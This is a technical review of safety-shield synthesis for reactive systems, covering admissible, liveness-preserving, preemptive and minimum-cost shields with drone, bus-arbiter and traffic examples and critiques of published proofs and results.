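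Nayak (2026) observes in a doctoral thesis that guarantees for automatically synthesized controllers depend on assumptions about their environment, and that existing methods often make these assumptions too restrictive. An admissible shield makes a milder assumption, because if it is false, recovery is slower but the system remains safe.

In the drone mission, better communication could make the premise unnecessary. The ground station already receives the drone's position. A planner that used it would continue from loc15 after the first correction, and the shield could copy the planner's next legal command. In 2017, Könighofer and colleagues moved in this direction with a drone shield that offers the operator only safe waypoints.

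## How an admissible shield is computed, and the drone mission results

An admissible shield must force recovery when possible and otherwise recover with the design's help. Humphrey and colleagues compute both behaviours from a single game, using the same kinds of monitors as in 2015. The main change is that the violation monitor no longer has a fail-safe state. It keeps the three-valued counter d from the 2015 Büchi construction and the output that declares recovery over, here called z. If an error occurs during recovery, the monitor handles it like any other error by setting d back to 2, the value for an ongoing recovery, and updating the set of tracked states.

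### A rule with three states

Humphrey and colleagues illustrate the monitor with a rule about two outputs, o₁ and o₂, written here as two digits. Its automaton has three safe states, F, S and T, and starts in F. In F, the legal outputs are 00, which keeps the automaton in F, and 11, which moves it to S. In S and T, the only legal output is 11, which moves it from S to T and from T back to F. The rule could describe a machine that may rest in F for any length of time but must complete a three-step cycle once it starts.

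| Tracked states | 00 | 01 or 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | F | F, S (error) | S |
| S | T (error) | T (error) | T |
| T | F (error) | F (error) | F |
| F, S | F | F, S, T (error) | S, T |
| S, T | F, T (error) | F, T (error) | F, T |
| F, T | F | F, S (error) | F, S |
| F, S, T | F | F, S, T (error) | F, S, T |

In the row for F, T, the published table lists F, S, T, while this one lists F, S. The T in the published entry must be a mistake, because no legal output leads from F or T to T.

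An error in S or T is harmless because 11 is the only legal output, so the shield outputs it and the design's position is known. After an error in F, the correct output could have been 00 or 11, so the design may now be in F or S. Only an output of 00 can show which, because 11 is legal in every state.

No k-stabilizing shield exists for this rule. Suppose the design makes an error in F and then outputs 11 at every step. The tracked set rotates through {F, S}, {S, T} and {F, T}. In two of these three sets the design may be in F, so its next output may legally be 00, which the shield can copy only if it is in F too. But a shield that copies every 11 is in F only every third step. No matter when the shield stops deviating for good, the design can therefore output 00 at a step when the shield must output 11.

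### Keeping every safe move

The next stage is a safety game, which the shield loses if it breaks the rule or deviates when d is 0. The 2015 method for k-stabilizing shields needed only one winning output per situation. Here the solver keeps the most permissive strategy, which contains every output that lets the shield stay safe forever. After an error in F, for example, it keeps both 00 and 11, because keeping only one might discard the output that leads to recovery.

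The safety game also determines when the shield may set z. Once d reaches 0, the shield must copy every legal output until the next error, so setting z is safe only if the shield can do that from its current position. With the three-state rule, it can't set z until the monitor tracks a single state and the shield is in that state too.

Humphrey and colleagues then build a Büchi game that contains only the safe moves. The shield wins if d is at most 1 infinitely often, so that recovery is over again and again. They solve this game in three parts, using a procedure from Faella:

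1. Compute the winning region and a winning strategy for it.
2. Inside that region, delete all the shield's moves that do not belong to this strategy.
3. In the remaining game, let the shield choose the design's moves as well as its own, and compute a winning strategy again.

The third part finds a cooperative strategy for the states where the shield cannot force a win. Without the deletions in the second part, this strategy could also leave the winning region and rely on help the shield does not need.

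### Counting the steps to recovery

The solver also assigns each state a number, which Humphrey and colleagues call its attractor number. States where recovery is over have number 0. In the first part, a state's number is the fewest steps within which the shield can force recovery, whatever the design does. In the third part, it is the fewest steps in which recovery is possible if the design makes the most helpful moves. To recover as fast as possible, the shield always chooses the output that leads to the state with the lowest number.

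After an error in F, the shield can output 00 and stay in F, or output 11 and move to S. From F, the assisted number is 1, because the shield can copy a 00 from the design and end recovery. From S, it is 2, because the shield has to pass through T before it and the design can both be in F. The shield therefore outputs 00. The trace below includes a second error during recovery.

| Step | Design | States tracked afterwards | Shield | Shield's state afterwards | Assisted number |
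|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 (error) | F, S | 00 | F | 1 |
| 1 | 10 (error) | F, S, T | 00 | F | 1 |
| 2 | 11 | F, S, T | 00 | F | 1 |
| 3 | 00 | F | 00 | F | 0 |
| 4 | 11 | S | 11 | S | 0 |

A 2015 shield with a fail-safe mode would have entered that mode at step 1. Here, the monitor instead adds T to the tracked states and recovery continues. At step 2, the shield could safely copy the design's 11, but this would move it to S and raise the number to 2. It instead deviates from a legal output to be ready for a 00, which arrives at step 3.

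The numbers count the steps until recovery ends, not the outputs that differ, so shields with the same numbers can deviate from the design by very different amounts. Suppose the design makes only the first error and then outputs 11 for a long time. One shield that follows the numbers copies every 11 and deviates at most once more, when the design outputs 00. Another outputs 00 at every step and deviates for as long as the design outputs 11. Both have the same assisted number at every step and end recovery at the same moment, so the algorithm may return either.

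### What the proof establishes

The claim that the resulting strategy is admissible rests on a theorem that Faella proved in 2008 and published in a 2009 conference paper. According to the theorem, a strategy is admissible if and only if it forces a win wherever one can be forced and, everywhere else, keeps it possible to win with the opponent's help.

To prove that these conditions are sufficient, Faella takes a strategy A that meets them and a strategy B that beats some opponent to whom A loses. At the point where the two first differ, no strategy can force a win, because otherwise A would have won. A win with the opponent's help must be possible, because B achieves one. Another opponent could therefore defeat B after B's move and help A win after A's move. Since A does better against that opponent, B does not dominate A. The conditions are also necessary, because if a strategy fails one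 of them at some point, switching to a better strategy from that point on produces a strategy that dominates the original.

The shield papers check only that their strategy wins from every winning state and that, from every state where help is enough to win, it can win with help. Faella's conditions also cover the history of the play. That history makes no difference for a memoryless strategy in a Büchi game, because only what happens infinitely often decides who wins. Faella also proves that the three-part procedure returns an admissible strategy for Büchi games and takes asymptotically no longer than finding an ordinary winning strategy.

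Faella's theorem does not cover how fast a shield recovers. Humphrey and colleagues state that winning strategies for Büchi games are "subgame optimal", and Könighofer and colleagues repeat this in 2017, but it is not true of every winning strategy. At the traffic crossing, a shield that answers gg with rg may need a second deviation, but its recovery still ends, so it can win a Büchi game just as a shield that answers with rr can. Only a strategy that follows the attractor numbers is guaranteed to be the fastest. *An O(n^2) Time Algorithm for Alternating Büchi Games* (Chatterjee and Henzinger, 2011) describes how the standard algorithm produces such a strategy, which moves to a lower-numbered state at each turn. An implementation that returned some other winning strategy could recover more slowly.

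The game has a more serious problem. To win, the shield must end recovery infinitely often against every design, including one that makes an error at every step and so keeps d at 2 forever. At the crossing, a design that always outputs gg does this, so the shield loses the Büchi game from every state even though a 1-stabilizing shield exists. The first part of the procedure then finds an empty winning region, and the third part relies on the design's help everywhere. With that help, both rg and rr lead to recovery one step after the error, so the algorithm as printed may choose rg.

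Shields with a fail-safe mode avoid this problem because a second error leads to an accepting state. The 2017 construction without that mode has the same flaw as the 2016 one. Könighofer and colleagues still report guaranteed recovery without a fail-safe mode for six combinations of bus rules, so their tool presumably excludes endless errors in a way the papers do not describe.

Treating each new error as the end of the previous recovery phase would fix the game for the crossing, but not for the three-state rule, where the design can always return to F, make an error and output 11 forever. The shield would still lose from every state, although it recovers at once from errors in S and T. A simpler game fits the 2016 definition better, because that definition considers one error at a time. The shield wins this game if it ends the current recovery phase or if a new error occurs first. One run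 of the Büchi algorithm's inner loop solves the game and gives the forced numbers. After recovery, the safe moves already ensure that the shield can copy the design until the next error.

Even with this repair, the shield's strategy may not be admissible when dominance is measured in steps. Two strategies can guarantee recovery within the same number of steps while one of them recovers sooner if the design helps. The faster one then dominates the other, but the forced numbers do not distinguish between them. In an example from Muvvala and colleagues' games with costs, two strategies both guarantee a cost of at most 10, but one can finish at a lower cost with the opponent's help, so the other is not admissible. They prove that there is always a memoryless strategy with the lowest worst-case cost and, among all strategies with that worst case, the lowest cost when the opponent helps. A shield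 could break ties in the same way.

### The printed time bound is too low

According to Humphrey and colleagues' theorem, synthesis takes O(2^|Q|) time, where |Q| is the number of states in the specification. The proof itself implies much more. It allows up to

m = (2 · 2^|Q| + |Q|) · 2 · |Q|

game states and m² edges. Multiplying the two, as for any Büchi game, gives m³, which grows like |Q|³ · 2^(3|Q|), the same as in the 2017 proof. The number of game states alone, roughly 4 · |Q| · 2^|Q|, already exceeds the printed bound.

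A faster solver would narrow the gap but not close it. Chatterjee and Henzinger reduced the time for solving Büchi games to quadratic in the number of states, which lowers the bound for shields to about |Q|² · 2^(2|Q|).

Like the 2015 bound, these formulas are a poor guide to actual running times. For the smallest drone specification, with 9 states, 2^|Q| is 512, while the proof's counts give 18,594 game states and an m³ of about 6.4 trillion, yet the tool needed only half a second. The proof assumes that every game state can lead to every other, but with three output signals, the design and the shield have at most 128 combinations of moves in each state. After building the monitor, the tool represents the game with binary decision diagrams, which can store large sets compactly.

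### Maps with 8, 15 and 31 waypoints

For the drone mission, Humphrey and colleagues tested three maps on the same type of machine as in 2015. The smallest map keeps the first eight of the original 15 waypoints, and the largest, with 31, essentially adds a copy of the original. The table shows half of the 20 results. "Sensor a" and "sensor b" are two versions of the rule about ground sensors, presumably one for each sensor.

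| Waypoints | Rules | States | Steps to assisted recovery | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | connections | 9 | 3 | 0.52 |
| 8 | connections, adversary, sensor a | 55 | 4 | 17 |
| 15 | connections | 16 | 5 | 12 |
| 15 | connections, communication, zone | 19 | 5 | 19 |
| 15 | connections, communication, zone, adversary | 23 | 5 | 28 |
| 15 | connections, sensor b | 64 | 6 | 169 |
| 15 | connections, communication, zone, sensor a | 100 | 6 | 307 |
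| 15 | connections, low battery | 115 | 7 | 690 |
| 31 | connections | 32 | 6 | 122 |
| 31 | connections, communication, zone, adversary | 38 | 6 | 238 |

Across all 20 results, assisted recovery takes 3 to 7 steps and synthesis takes 0.52 to 690 seconds. An engineer computes a shield once, before the mission, so even the longest time is acceptable.

A shield can take longer to compute on a larger map even when the specification has fewer states. A specification with 55 states on the small map took 17 seconds, while one with 32 states on the large map took 122 seconds. Larger maps need more output signals to encode the waypoints, and each extra signal doubles the number of possible outputs for both the design and the shield. On a given map, the rules with deadlines take the longest because the automaton has to count the steps since a sensor report or battery warning.

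No experiment combines all six rules, or even the sensor rule with the battery rule. If each rule multiplied the number of states by the same factor as in the separate tests, the full mission on the original map would need about 3,500 states, 30 times as many as the largest specification tested. The episode in which the drone falls behind its planner depends mainly on the rules about connections and the restricted zone, which the tests cover together. So the results support that example but do not show that the tool can handle the whole mission.

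The number of steps to recovery always assumes that the design makes the most helpful moves. It is not an average or an upper limit. In the drone episode, a single loiter at the right moment was enough, so a figure of 5 for the same map must describe harder situations. The drone may be further from the planner's assumed position, or the monitor may need several commands to narrow down that position.

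### The cost of tolerating further errors

Könighofer and colleagues compared shields with and without a fail-safe mode on the bus arbiter and on common types of rules. For the three bus combinations that had no k-stabilizing shield, removing the mode raised the longest synthesis time from 432 to 786 seconds. For the other six, guaranteed recovery took 1 or 2 steps with the mode and 2 to 5 without it.

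The circuit can grow much more. For the rule about locked bursts, the 1-stabilizing shield needed 77 gates and the admissible shield 271. For the rule that once q holds, p must hold before r does, with a deadline of 12 steps, removing the fail-safe mode raised the time from 5.4 to 168 seconds and the size from 2,901 to 49,840 gates. Removing the mode can also shrink the circuit. For the rule that q never holds or p eventually follows some q, with a deadline of 256 steps, it reduced the size from 890 gates to 150.

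Humphrey and colleagues give no circuit sizes for the drone shields and report no flights, simulations or trials with operators. They therefore did not measure how often a real operator's commands would let the shield recover, or how long the drone would deviate from its planner's commands. An engineer could get a first estimate by replaying the planner's commands from recorded missions through the shield and counting the steps until the shield's output matches them again. This is possible because the planner in their scenario continues as if the shield had changed nothing. However, the replay would not show how operators might change their orders after seeing the drone fly somewhere else.

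## 2017: preserving the system's own progress and explaining corrections to people

A shield can obey its rules and recover from every error, yet still prevent the design from ever reaching its goals. Könighofer and colleagues demonstrate this in their 2017 article with an arbiter that hands out two resources. The arbiter satisfies two liveness properties by granting resource 1 infinitely often and resource 2 infinitely often. A safety rule requires it to answer certain requests by granting exactly one resource, but the arbiter grants both. The table compares their shield's correction with that of a second shield, which alternates between the two legal corrections.

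| Step | Request | Arbiter grants | Shield in the article | Alternating shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| 2 | yes | 1 and 2 (error) | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | no | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| 4 | yes | 1 and 2 (error) | 2 | 1 |

These steps repeat forever. The article's shield deviates for only one step per error, but clients never receive resource 1, which the arbiter granted at every request. The alternating shield deviates just as often and preserves both properties, provided the rule treats the two corrections alike. The usual algorithm cannot produce the alternating shield because its strategies are memoryless. They always make the same correction in the same game state, and that state recurs with each request.

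With a k-stabilizing shield that has no fail-safe mode, this problem arises only if the design keeps making errors forever. If the errors stop, the shield eventually copies the design's outputs permanently, so whatever the design does infinitely often still happens infinitely often. The only goal that can be lost is one the design meets once, at a step the shield changes. With an admissible shield, a single error can be enough to cause the problem. For example, the drone's planner might command a patrol between loc12 and loc13 forever while the drone flies between loc14 and loc15. The planner's commands then include loc12 infinitely often, but the drone never returns there.

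### A game with two conditions

A shield that deviates only when it must cannot enforce liveness, so Könighofer and colleagues define a weaker requirement. A shield is *liveness-preserving* for a given set of properties if every property in the set that the design satisfies without the shield also holds with it. The engineer must list the properties but need not prove that the design satisfies them.

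To build such a shield, they replace the Büchi game with a Streett game. Its winning condition consists of pairs of state sets (E, F). For each pair, a play that visits E infinitely often must also visit F infinitely often. The game has two pairs:

- In the shielding pair, E contains all states and F contains those in which recovery is over. Every infinite play visits E infinitely often, so this is the old Büchi condition.
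- The liveness-preservation pair compares two copies of the automaton for the liveness properties. One reads the design's outputs and the other reads the shield's. If the first copy satisfies all the properties, the second must do so too.

A counter that waits for each property in turn reduces the comparison to a single pair. In the arbiter example, the counter also gives the shield the memory it needs by recording which resource is still due. The game contains only safe moves, so the shield cannot preserve liveness by breaking a safety rule or by deviating outside a recovery phase.

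In this extension, a winning strategy for the Streett game gives a liveness-preserving k-stabilizing shield, and an admissible strategy gives a liveness-preserving admissible shield.

However, the game protects the properties only if the design satisfies all of them, whereas the definition protects each one separately. If the engineer lists a third property that the arbiter does not satisfy, the second pair imposes no constraint, and the shield may again grant resource 2 every time. Using a separate pair for each property would match the definition but make the game harder to solve.

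An admissible shield may also break a liveness property that the design satisfies, and only a winning strategy rules this out. Where the shield cannot force both conditions, its strategy only has to make them achievable with the design's help. The design can "help" with the second condition by failing its own liveness properties, since the shield then has nothing to preserve. The shielding pair also has the same flaw as the Büchi game when a design makes endless errors. The article's experiments do not include a liveness-preserving shield, so the extension's overhead is unknown.

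Later shields treat liveness differently. The shield in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) blocks any action that would let the environment prevent the goal forever. This keeps the goal achievable but does not make the agent pursue it, so the agent can delay forever without violating the specification. The shield in *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) does enforce liveness, by making a learned controller more likely to pick actions that make progress. A user can adjust the strength of this shift while the system runs. This shield needs a graph of the system's possible moves, whereas the 2017 construction needs only the safety rules and the liveness properties.

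### New results for the bus arbiter

The experiments compare k-stabilizing and admissible shields, each with and without a fail-safe mode. The table gives the results for the AMBA bus arbiter. The steps in the last three rows assume that the arbiter cooperates with the shield.

| Guarantees | Type | Steps to recovery (with / without fail-safe mode) | Seconds (with / without) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | k-stabilizing | 1 / 2 | 0.1 / 0.1 |
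| 1, 2 | k-stabilizing | 1 / 2 | 0.1 / 0.6 |
| 1, 2, 3 | k-stabilizing | 1 / 5 | 0.1 / 0.26 |
| 1, 2, 4 | k-stabilizing | 2 / 2 | 7.8 / 12 |
| 1, 3, 4 | k-stabilizing | 2 / 5 | 65 / 117 |
| 1, 2, 3, 5 | k-stabilizing | 2 / 5 | 242 / 325 |
| 1, 2, 4, 5 | admissible | 1 / 2 | 45 / 66 |
| 2, 3, 4 | admissible | 2 / 5 | 98 / 129 |
| 1, 3, 4, 5 | admissible | 2 / 5 | 432 / 786 |

For the six combinations that took more than a second, removing the fail-safe mode increased the time by 32% to 82%. Könighofer and colleagues conclude that for these rules the mode does not save enough time to justify losing the ability to recover from frequent errors.

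In eight of the nine rows, recovery takes more steps without the mode. The 2017 version of the mode uses an on/off flag instead of the 2015 counter, so two errors in a row trigger it even when k = 1. A shield without the mode has to recover from such errors too, which can take longer.

For common specification patterns without a deadline, removing the mode had little downside. The shields without it took at most 0.03 seconds to build, and the largest had 58 gates instead of 12.

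### Letting the operator choose

In the second half of the article, the commands come from a person who flies the drone. Könighofer and colleagues place the shield before the operator instead of after. At each step, this *preemptive shield* removes the unsafe waypoints from the menu, and the operator picks from the rest. If q is the current state of the safety automaton, σ_I the input, A the set of actions and W the winning region, the menu is

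{a ∈ A | δ(q, σ_I, a) ∈ W}.

The shield then reads the operator's choice and updates q. As long as q is in W, the menu contains at least one action.

A shield placed after the design must choose among equally safe corrections, and a bad choice can prolong recovery. The preemptive shield leaves that choice to the operator, who knows the mission. It needs no violation monitor and no k, because the operator never issues a wrong command and the chosen action is never in doubt. The drone also cannot fall behind its planner in the way Humphrey and colleagues described.

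The 2016 scenario included commands that faulty software or a poor radio link corrupts on the way to the drone. A shield that acts before the operator's decision cannot correct those, so a system also exposed to these errors would need a second shield near the autopilot.

Researchers now call the two placements pre-shields and post-shields. Cano and colleagues derive both from the same maximally permissive strategy, which contains every action that keeps a win possible. The pre-shield offers exactly these actions, while the post-shield keeps the proposed action if it is among them and otherwise offers them as alternatives.

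### Explaining a missing waypoint

An operator who finds a waypoint disabled needs to know why, but the full specification may have thousands of states. Könighofer and colleagues generate an explanation in three stages, using techniques for debugging specifications.

The first stage finds an *unsafe core*, a set of rules that is enough to make the action unsafe in the current situation but would not be enough if any rule were removed. The algorithm can also drop irrelevant signals. An action may have several cores. For example, if a waypoint has no direct connection to the drone's position and also lies in a zone the drone must leave, either rule alone explains why it is disabled.

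The second stage computes a *counterstrategy*, a way for the environment to choose future inputs that leads to a violation whatever the operator does. These inputs may depend on the operator's later commands, which makes a counterstrategy hard to read. The third stage therefore searches for a *countertrace*, a single fixed sequence of inputs that leads to a violation against every sequence of commands. A countertrace does not always exist and can take a lot of computation to find, so the search uses a heuristic. The operator then sees a graph of the plays that remain possible against the countertrace, or against the counterstrategy if the search fails.

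For example, suppose a waypoint is eleven flights from the landing site. Flying there breaks no rule at that moment, but a low-battery warning on arrival would leave the drone only ten steps to make eleven flights. The core consists of the connection rule and the battery rule, and the countertrace is the low-battery warning. Neither rule is enough alone. Without the connection rule, for instance, the drone could fly straight back.

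The shield removes every unsafe waypoint and no others, even when the reason is hard to explain, so the explanations do not affect which waypoints remain.

### The mission-planning case study

Könighofer and colleagues connected their shield to AMASE, a flight simulator for drones, using the 15-waypoint map and six rules from 2016. In their example, the drone is at loc11 and has spent two steps in the restricted zone. It can only reach loc3, loc10 and loc12 or stay at loc11, so the connection rule disables all other waypoints. The zone rule disables loc11 and loc12, which leaves the operator a choice between loc3 and loc10. A corner of the screen shows why the waypoints are disabled.

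The preemptive shields were much faster to compute than the admissible shields of 2016 for the same rules.

| Rules | States | Admissible shield, 2016 (seconds) | Preemptive shield with explanations, 2017 (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| connections | 16 | 12 | 0.01 |
| connections, communication, zone | 19 | 19 | 0.27 |
| connections, communication, zone, adversary | 23 | 28 | 0.92 |
| connections, sensor b | 64 | 169 | 0.5 |
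| connections, communication, zone, sensor a | 100 | 307 | 12.48 |
| connections, low battery | 115 | 690 | 1.6 |

Most of the 25- to 1,200-fold speedup must come from dropping the subset construction and the Büchi game, since a preemptive shield has only as many states as the specification. The 2017 computer was also faster, but not by enough to explain differences that large.

The remaining computing time grows because of the explanations. To find unsafe cores, the tool computes a shield for every subset of the rules, which means 3 shields for two rules, 15 for four and 63 for six. Adding a third rule to the connection rule and sensor rule a left the specification at 84 states but raised the time from 0.9 to 3.95 seconds. The published times stop at four rules, although the simulation used all six.

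The case study shows that the tool can produce menus and reasons for a realistic map. Because no operators took part, it did not test whether the reasons help anyone plan a mission.

### Later explanations

*Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) applies similar ideas to help engineers find out why no shield exists for a specification. In one example, the input x and the output y are whole numbers. If x is below 2, the next y must be above 1. If x is 2 or more, the current y must be below x. No shield can handle the input 1 followed by 2, because the second y would have to be a whole number above 1 and below 2.

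They call such a fixed sequence an unconditional explanation, which plays the same role as a countertrace. A conditional explanation, like a counterstrategy, lets later inputs depend on earlier outputs. It can be shorter. For another specification, the unconditional explanation takes four steps and the conditional one takes two. But finding a conditional explanation takes far longer. With their faster method, searching for unconditional explanations of up to 100 steps took 8 to 14 seconds per benchmark after preprocessing. Searching for conditional ones of up to 10 steps took from 341 seconds to about an hour and a half.

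The two kinds of explanation can also reveal different mistakes in a specification. In an example with a drone in wind, the unconditional explanation showed that the specification allowed wind too strong for any controller to handle. The conditional one showed that it allowed the wind to reverse from one step to the next, which is unrealistic. An engineer could correct both assumptions.

When an assumption fails during operation, Georgescu and colleagues repair the specification automatically. In their example, a mine pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, and the specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the algorithm weakens the assumptions first, and weakens the requirements only if necessary. People can read the repaired rules to see what changed.

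Other methods explain a shield as a whole or justify its individual decisions in writing. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) represents a shield as a hierarchy of decision trees, the top one sorting situations into safe, critical, dangerous and unsafe. The trees are several orders of magnitude smaller than the shield. *ShieldAgent* (2025) presents a guardrail for AI agents that gives a verdict on each action, flags any rules the action violates and provides a written justification.

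*Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) tested such systems with 83 people in a driving simulator, divided into three groups. One group drove without help. Another had a filter that, like a shield, waited until the last safe moment and then took over completely. The third had a filter that began earlier and changed the driver's steering and pedal inputs as little as safety allowed.

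The early filter intervened for 30.3% of the driving time, compared with 19.7% for the last-moment filter, but its average correction over the session was smaller, at 0.184 compared with 0.305 on the study's scale. Its drivers felt significantly more in control, and it was at least as safe. For these drivers, fewer steps of deviation did not mean less interference. Because the filters differed in both the size and the timing of their corrections, the study cannot separate the effects of the two.

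Both filters also displayed arrows showing the direction and size of each correction. Drivers rated how well they understood the interventions, but Oh and colleagues report no significant difference between the filters. They did not test either filter without the arrows, so the study did not measure the effect of these explanations.

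## From 2019: measuring and pricing deviation

In the driving study by Oh and colleagues, ranking the filters by how long they intervened gave the opposite order from ranking them by how strongly they intervened. The guarantees of the shields designed from 2015 to 2017 were similarly hard to compare because each design defined deviation differently. Pandya and Wakankar expressed these guarantees as formulas in one logic and used one tool to build shields for all of them.

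The tool comes from *DCSYNTH* by Wakankar, Pandya and Matteplackel (2017). They distinguish hard requirements, which a controller must satisfy at every step, from soft requirements, which it satisfies as far as possible and in order of priority. They had already used soft requirements to build shields against burst errors. The tool's logic, Quantified Discrete Duration Calculus, describes stretches of a run by properties such as their length or how often a signal is true in them. In the 2019 method, the safety rule and a chosen limit on deviation are both hard requirements, and the shield deviates as little as it can while satisfying them.

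### Four limits on deviation

Pandya and Wakankar compare four hard limits.

| Shield | Hard limit |
|---|---|
| Burst-error shield | none |
| Shield with a limit on every run | at most k consecutive deviations |
| k-stabilizing shield | at most k consecutive deviations while the design is correct |
| e,d-shield | at most d deviations in any interval with at most e errors |

The second limit is too strict for most rules, because a long run of errors can force an equally long run of deviations. It can work when correcting one output makes the next one harmless. Suppose an output must never be true twice in a row and the design sets it to true at every step. A shield that changes every second output to false never deviates for more than one step at a time.

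The third limit avoids this problem by counting only deviations that occur while the design is correct. Besides the extra step mentioned earlier, it differs from the 2015 definition in that an error interrupts the count, so the limit starts afresh after each error and the shield needs no fail-safe mode. This resembles Bloem and colleagues' variant that resets the counter. But the formula limits only unbroken runs of deviations, so a shield could deviate for k steps, copy the design once and start deviating again without a new error, which the 2015 counter forbids.

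The two definitions also differ on when an error happens. Under the 2015 definition, an error is an output that leaves the winning region, even if the rule has not yet been violated. For Pandya and Wakankar, an error is a violation of the rule. In the earlier example with the states r₀, r₁ and rₓ, the shield must correct an output that leads to r₁ before the design has violated anything, and the 2019 formula counts that correction towards k.

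The new e,d-shield limits the total number of deviations, instead of their duration, over a whole burst of errors. With e = 3 and d = 5, the shield may deviate at most five times from the start of a burst of three errors until the next error arrives, however the deviations are spread out. Dividing a long execution into intervals with e errors each shows that the shield averages at most d/e deviations per error in the long run.

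A k-stabilizing shield with a counter reset also satisfies an e,d-limit if both use the same notion of error. An interval may begin just after an error, when k − 1 steps of recovery remain, and each of the e errors inside it permits up to k more deviations. The total is at most (e + 1)k − 1, which is three for k = 2 and e = 1. The converse fails because an e,d-shield can deviate long after an error, for example at step 100 after correcting an error at step 0. It can even deviate d times before the first error, since an interval without errors also contains at most e of them. The hard limit alone therefore doesn't prevent unnecessary deviation.

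### Looking ahead

Several shields usually satisfy the same hard limit. Pandya and Wakankar choose among them by minimizing the expected deviation over the next H steps. Let c(o, o′) be the cost of replacing the design's output o with o′, for example the number of signals that change. The least expected cost over the next n steps from a state s is

V_n(s) = average over all inputs i and outputs o of min { c(o, o′) + V_{n−1}(s′) },

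where the minimum covers the outputs o′ that the hard requirements permit, s′ is the state that i and o′ lead to, and V₀ is 0 everywhere. Computing V₁, V₂ and so on in turn is called value iteration. At each step, the shield then picks the output with the smallest sum of immediate cost and V_H of the next state. With H = 0 it considers only the immediate cost, and this gives the burst-error shield in its 2019 form.

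A small example shows the benefit of a longer horizon. When signal r is true, p must be true at every step until q is true. If q is true in the same step as r, the requirement is already met. Suppose r is true while p and q are both false, which breaks the rule. The shield can set p to true, which leaves the requirement in force, or set q to true, which ends it. Either correction changes one signal, so a shield with H = 0 ranks them equally.

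The choice between setting p and setting q already matters at the next step. Suppose all three signals are random, with true and false equally likely. If the duty is open, the next output breaks the rule when p and q are both false, which has probability 1/4. If no duty is open, the output breaks the rule only when r is also true, which has probability 1/8. The expected cost over both steps is therefore 1.25 for setting p, which leaves the duty open, and 1.125 for setting q, which does not.

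The advantage persists in the long run. The table compares a shield that always sets p with one that always sets q.

| Correction | Chance that a duty opens | Chance that an open duty ends | Share of time with an open duty | Share of steps with a deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| set p | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| set q | 1/8 | 3/4 | 1/7 | 1/7 |

The second shield leaves 85.7% of all outputs unchanged, compared with 83.3% for the first, so it avoids one in seven of the first shield's deviations. Pandya and Wakankar measured the same two values for a rule of this kind, 0.833 with H = 0 and 0.857 with H = 10.

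An average can hide a bad worst case, so they also computed the longest possible run of deviations, which is infinite for some shields. The rule from Wu and colleagues' 2016 paper shows how a shield can have a low average and an infinite worst case. Under that rule, a shield that resolves ties badly deviates forever if the input stays at 0 and the design keeps outputting 00. With three random signals, this combination has a probability of 1/8 at each step, so ten in a row occur about once in a billion attempts and hardly affect the average. But a real design that has settled into a fixed pattern could produce the combination at every step.

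### What the random design leaves out

All the expected values assume that the inputs and the design's outputs are uniformly random. A design with random outputs makes errors constantly and follows no strategy, whereas a shield usually guards a design that is almost always right and often repeats its behavior. The values can therefore be used to rank shields under random behavior, but not to predict how often a shield would deviate in use.

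The assumption can also lead to a poor shield. Under the earlier rule with two permanent branches, the output must either be 10 at every step or begin with 0 at every step. A random design differs from the first branch by an average of one signal per step and from the second by half a signal. If the design starts with 10, which is legal, and the shield copies it, the expected number of signals changed over the next ten steps is 10. If the shield outputs 00 instead, it changes one signal immediately and an expected 5 over the next ten steps. Minimizing expected changes therefore overrides a correct output. If the design was going to output 10 forever, copying it would have required no changes, but the shield now deviates at every step. A hard limit on deviations while the design is correct would rule this out.

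The shield's choice also depends on whether cost is measured in changed lights or in steps with a deviation. When the controller at the traffic crossing outputs gg while the farm road has green, the shield can answer with rg, which changes one light, or rr, which changes two. At worst, rg leads to a second deviation in which the shield turns one more light red, bringing its total to two. If cost is measured in lights, rr is therefore no better than rg over any horizon. If it is measured in steps, both have a cost of 1 now and rr is better as soon as the shield looks one step ahead, so reproducing the 2015 shield's behaviour requires counting steps.

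These costs do not distinguish between output signals. They do not specify which part's output a shield should change when a system has several parts, or how to measure changes to numerical outputs such as a steering angle, where the size of a correction matters as much as its frequency.

### Which agent to correct

When two drones head for the same charging station, a shield can prevent the collision by redirecting either one. *Synthesis of Minimum-Cost Shields for Multi-agent Systems* (Bharadwaj, Bloem and colleagues, 2019) lets the engineer assign costs to these options. The shield reads the outputs of all the agents and may change any of them. An interference cost function assigns 0 if the shield changes nothing and a positive whole number otherwise. The paper proposes two standard versions, one that assigns 1 for any change and one that adds 1 for each agent whose output changes. The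 engineer can also set a higher cost for changing some agents' outputs, for example to avoid redirecting a drone with an urgent delivery.

The costs accumulate over a deviation period, an unbroken run of steps at which the shield's output differs from the system's. A shield is *locally optimal* if, after every possible history, no other shield has a lower worst-case cost for the deviation period. This criterion ignores costs after the period ends. A low-cost correction may therefore leave the drones where the next error has a high cost to correct, which is acceptable only if errors are rare.

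The earlier methods assumed a correct design whose outputs had been corrupted, and used the subset construction to track what the correct outputs might have been. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead attribute errors to a real bug in how the agents interact. Engineers often develop agents separately, each with its own goals, and neglect the rules for the group. The shield therefore checks only whether each output is acceptable given what the shield has already released. This removes the exponential subset construction and leaves a safety game with at most four times as many states as the specification.

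In this game, the shield may deviate only when the current output is wrong, so a deviation period lasts exactly as long as an unbroken run of wrong outputs. To keep the worst-case cost finite, Bharadwaj and colleagues assume that no such run is longer than b steps, and they add a counter to the game to check this. If a run exceeds b, the shield remains safe and still changes only wrong outputs, but the limit on cost no longer applies.

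The assumption about b depends on the shield as well as the agents. For example, one controller at the crossing outputs gg once and then gr. Its run of wrong outputs has length 1 if the shield replaces gg with rr, and length 2 if the shield replaces it with rg. With b = 1, the controller therefore satisfies the assumption with the first shield and violates it with the second. The game then does not count the resulting cost against the second shield, even though that shield's choice caused the violation. A larger b does not help, because in the worst case the controller outputs gg for all b steps and both shields incur the same cost. Minimizing the worst-case cost therefore determines which agent to correct, but it does not always select the shield that recovers sooner, whereas choosing the smallest k does.

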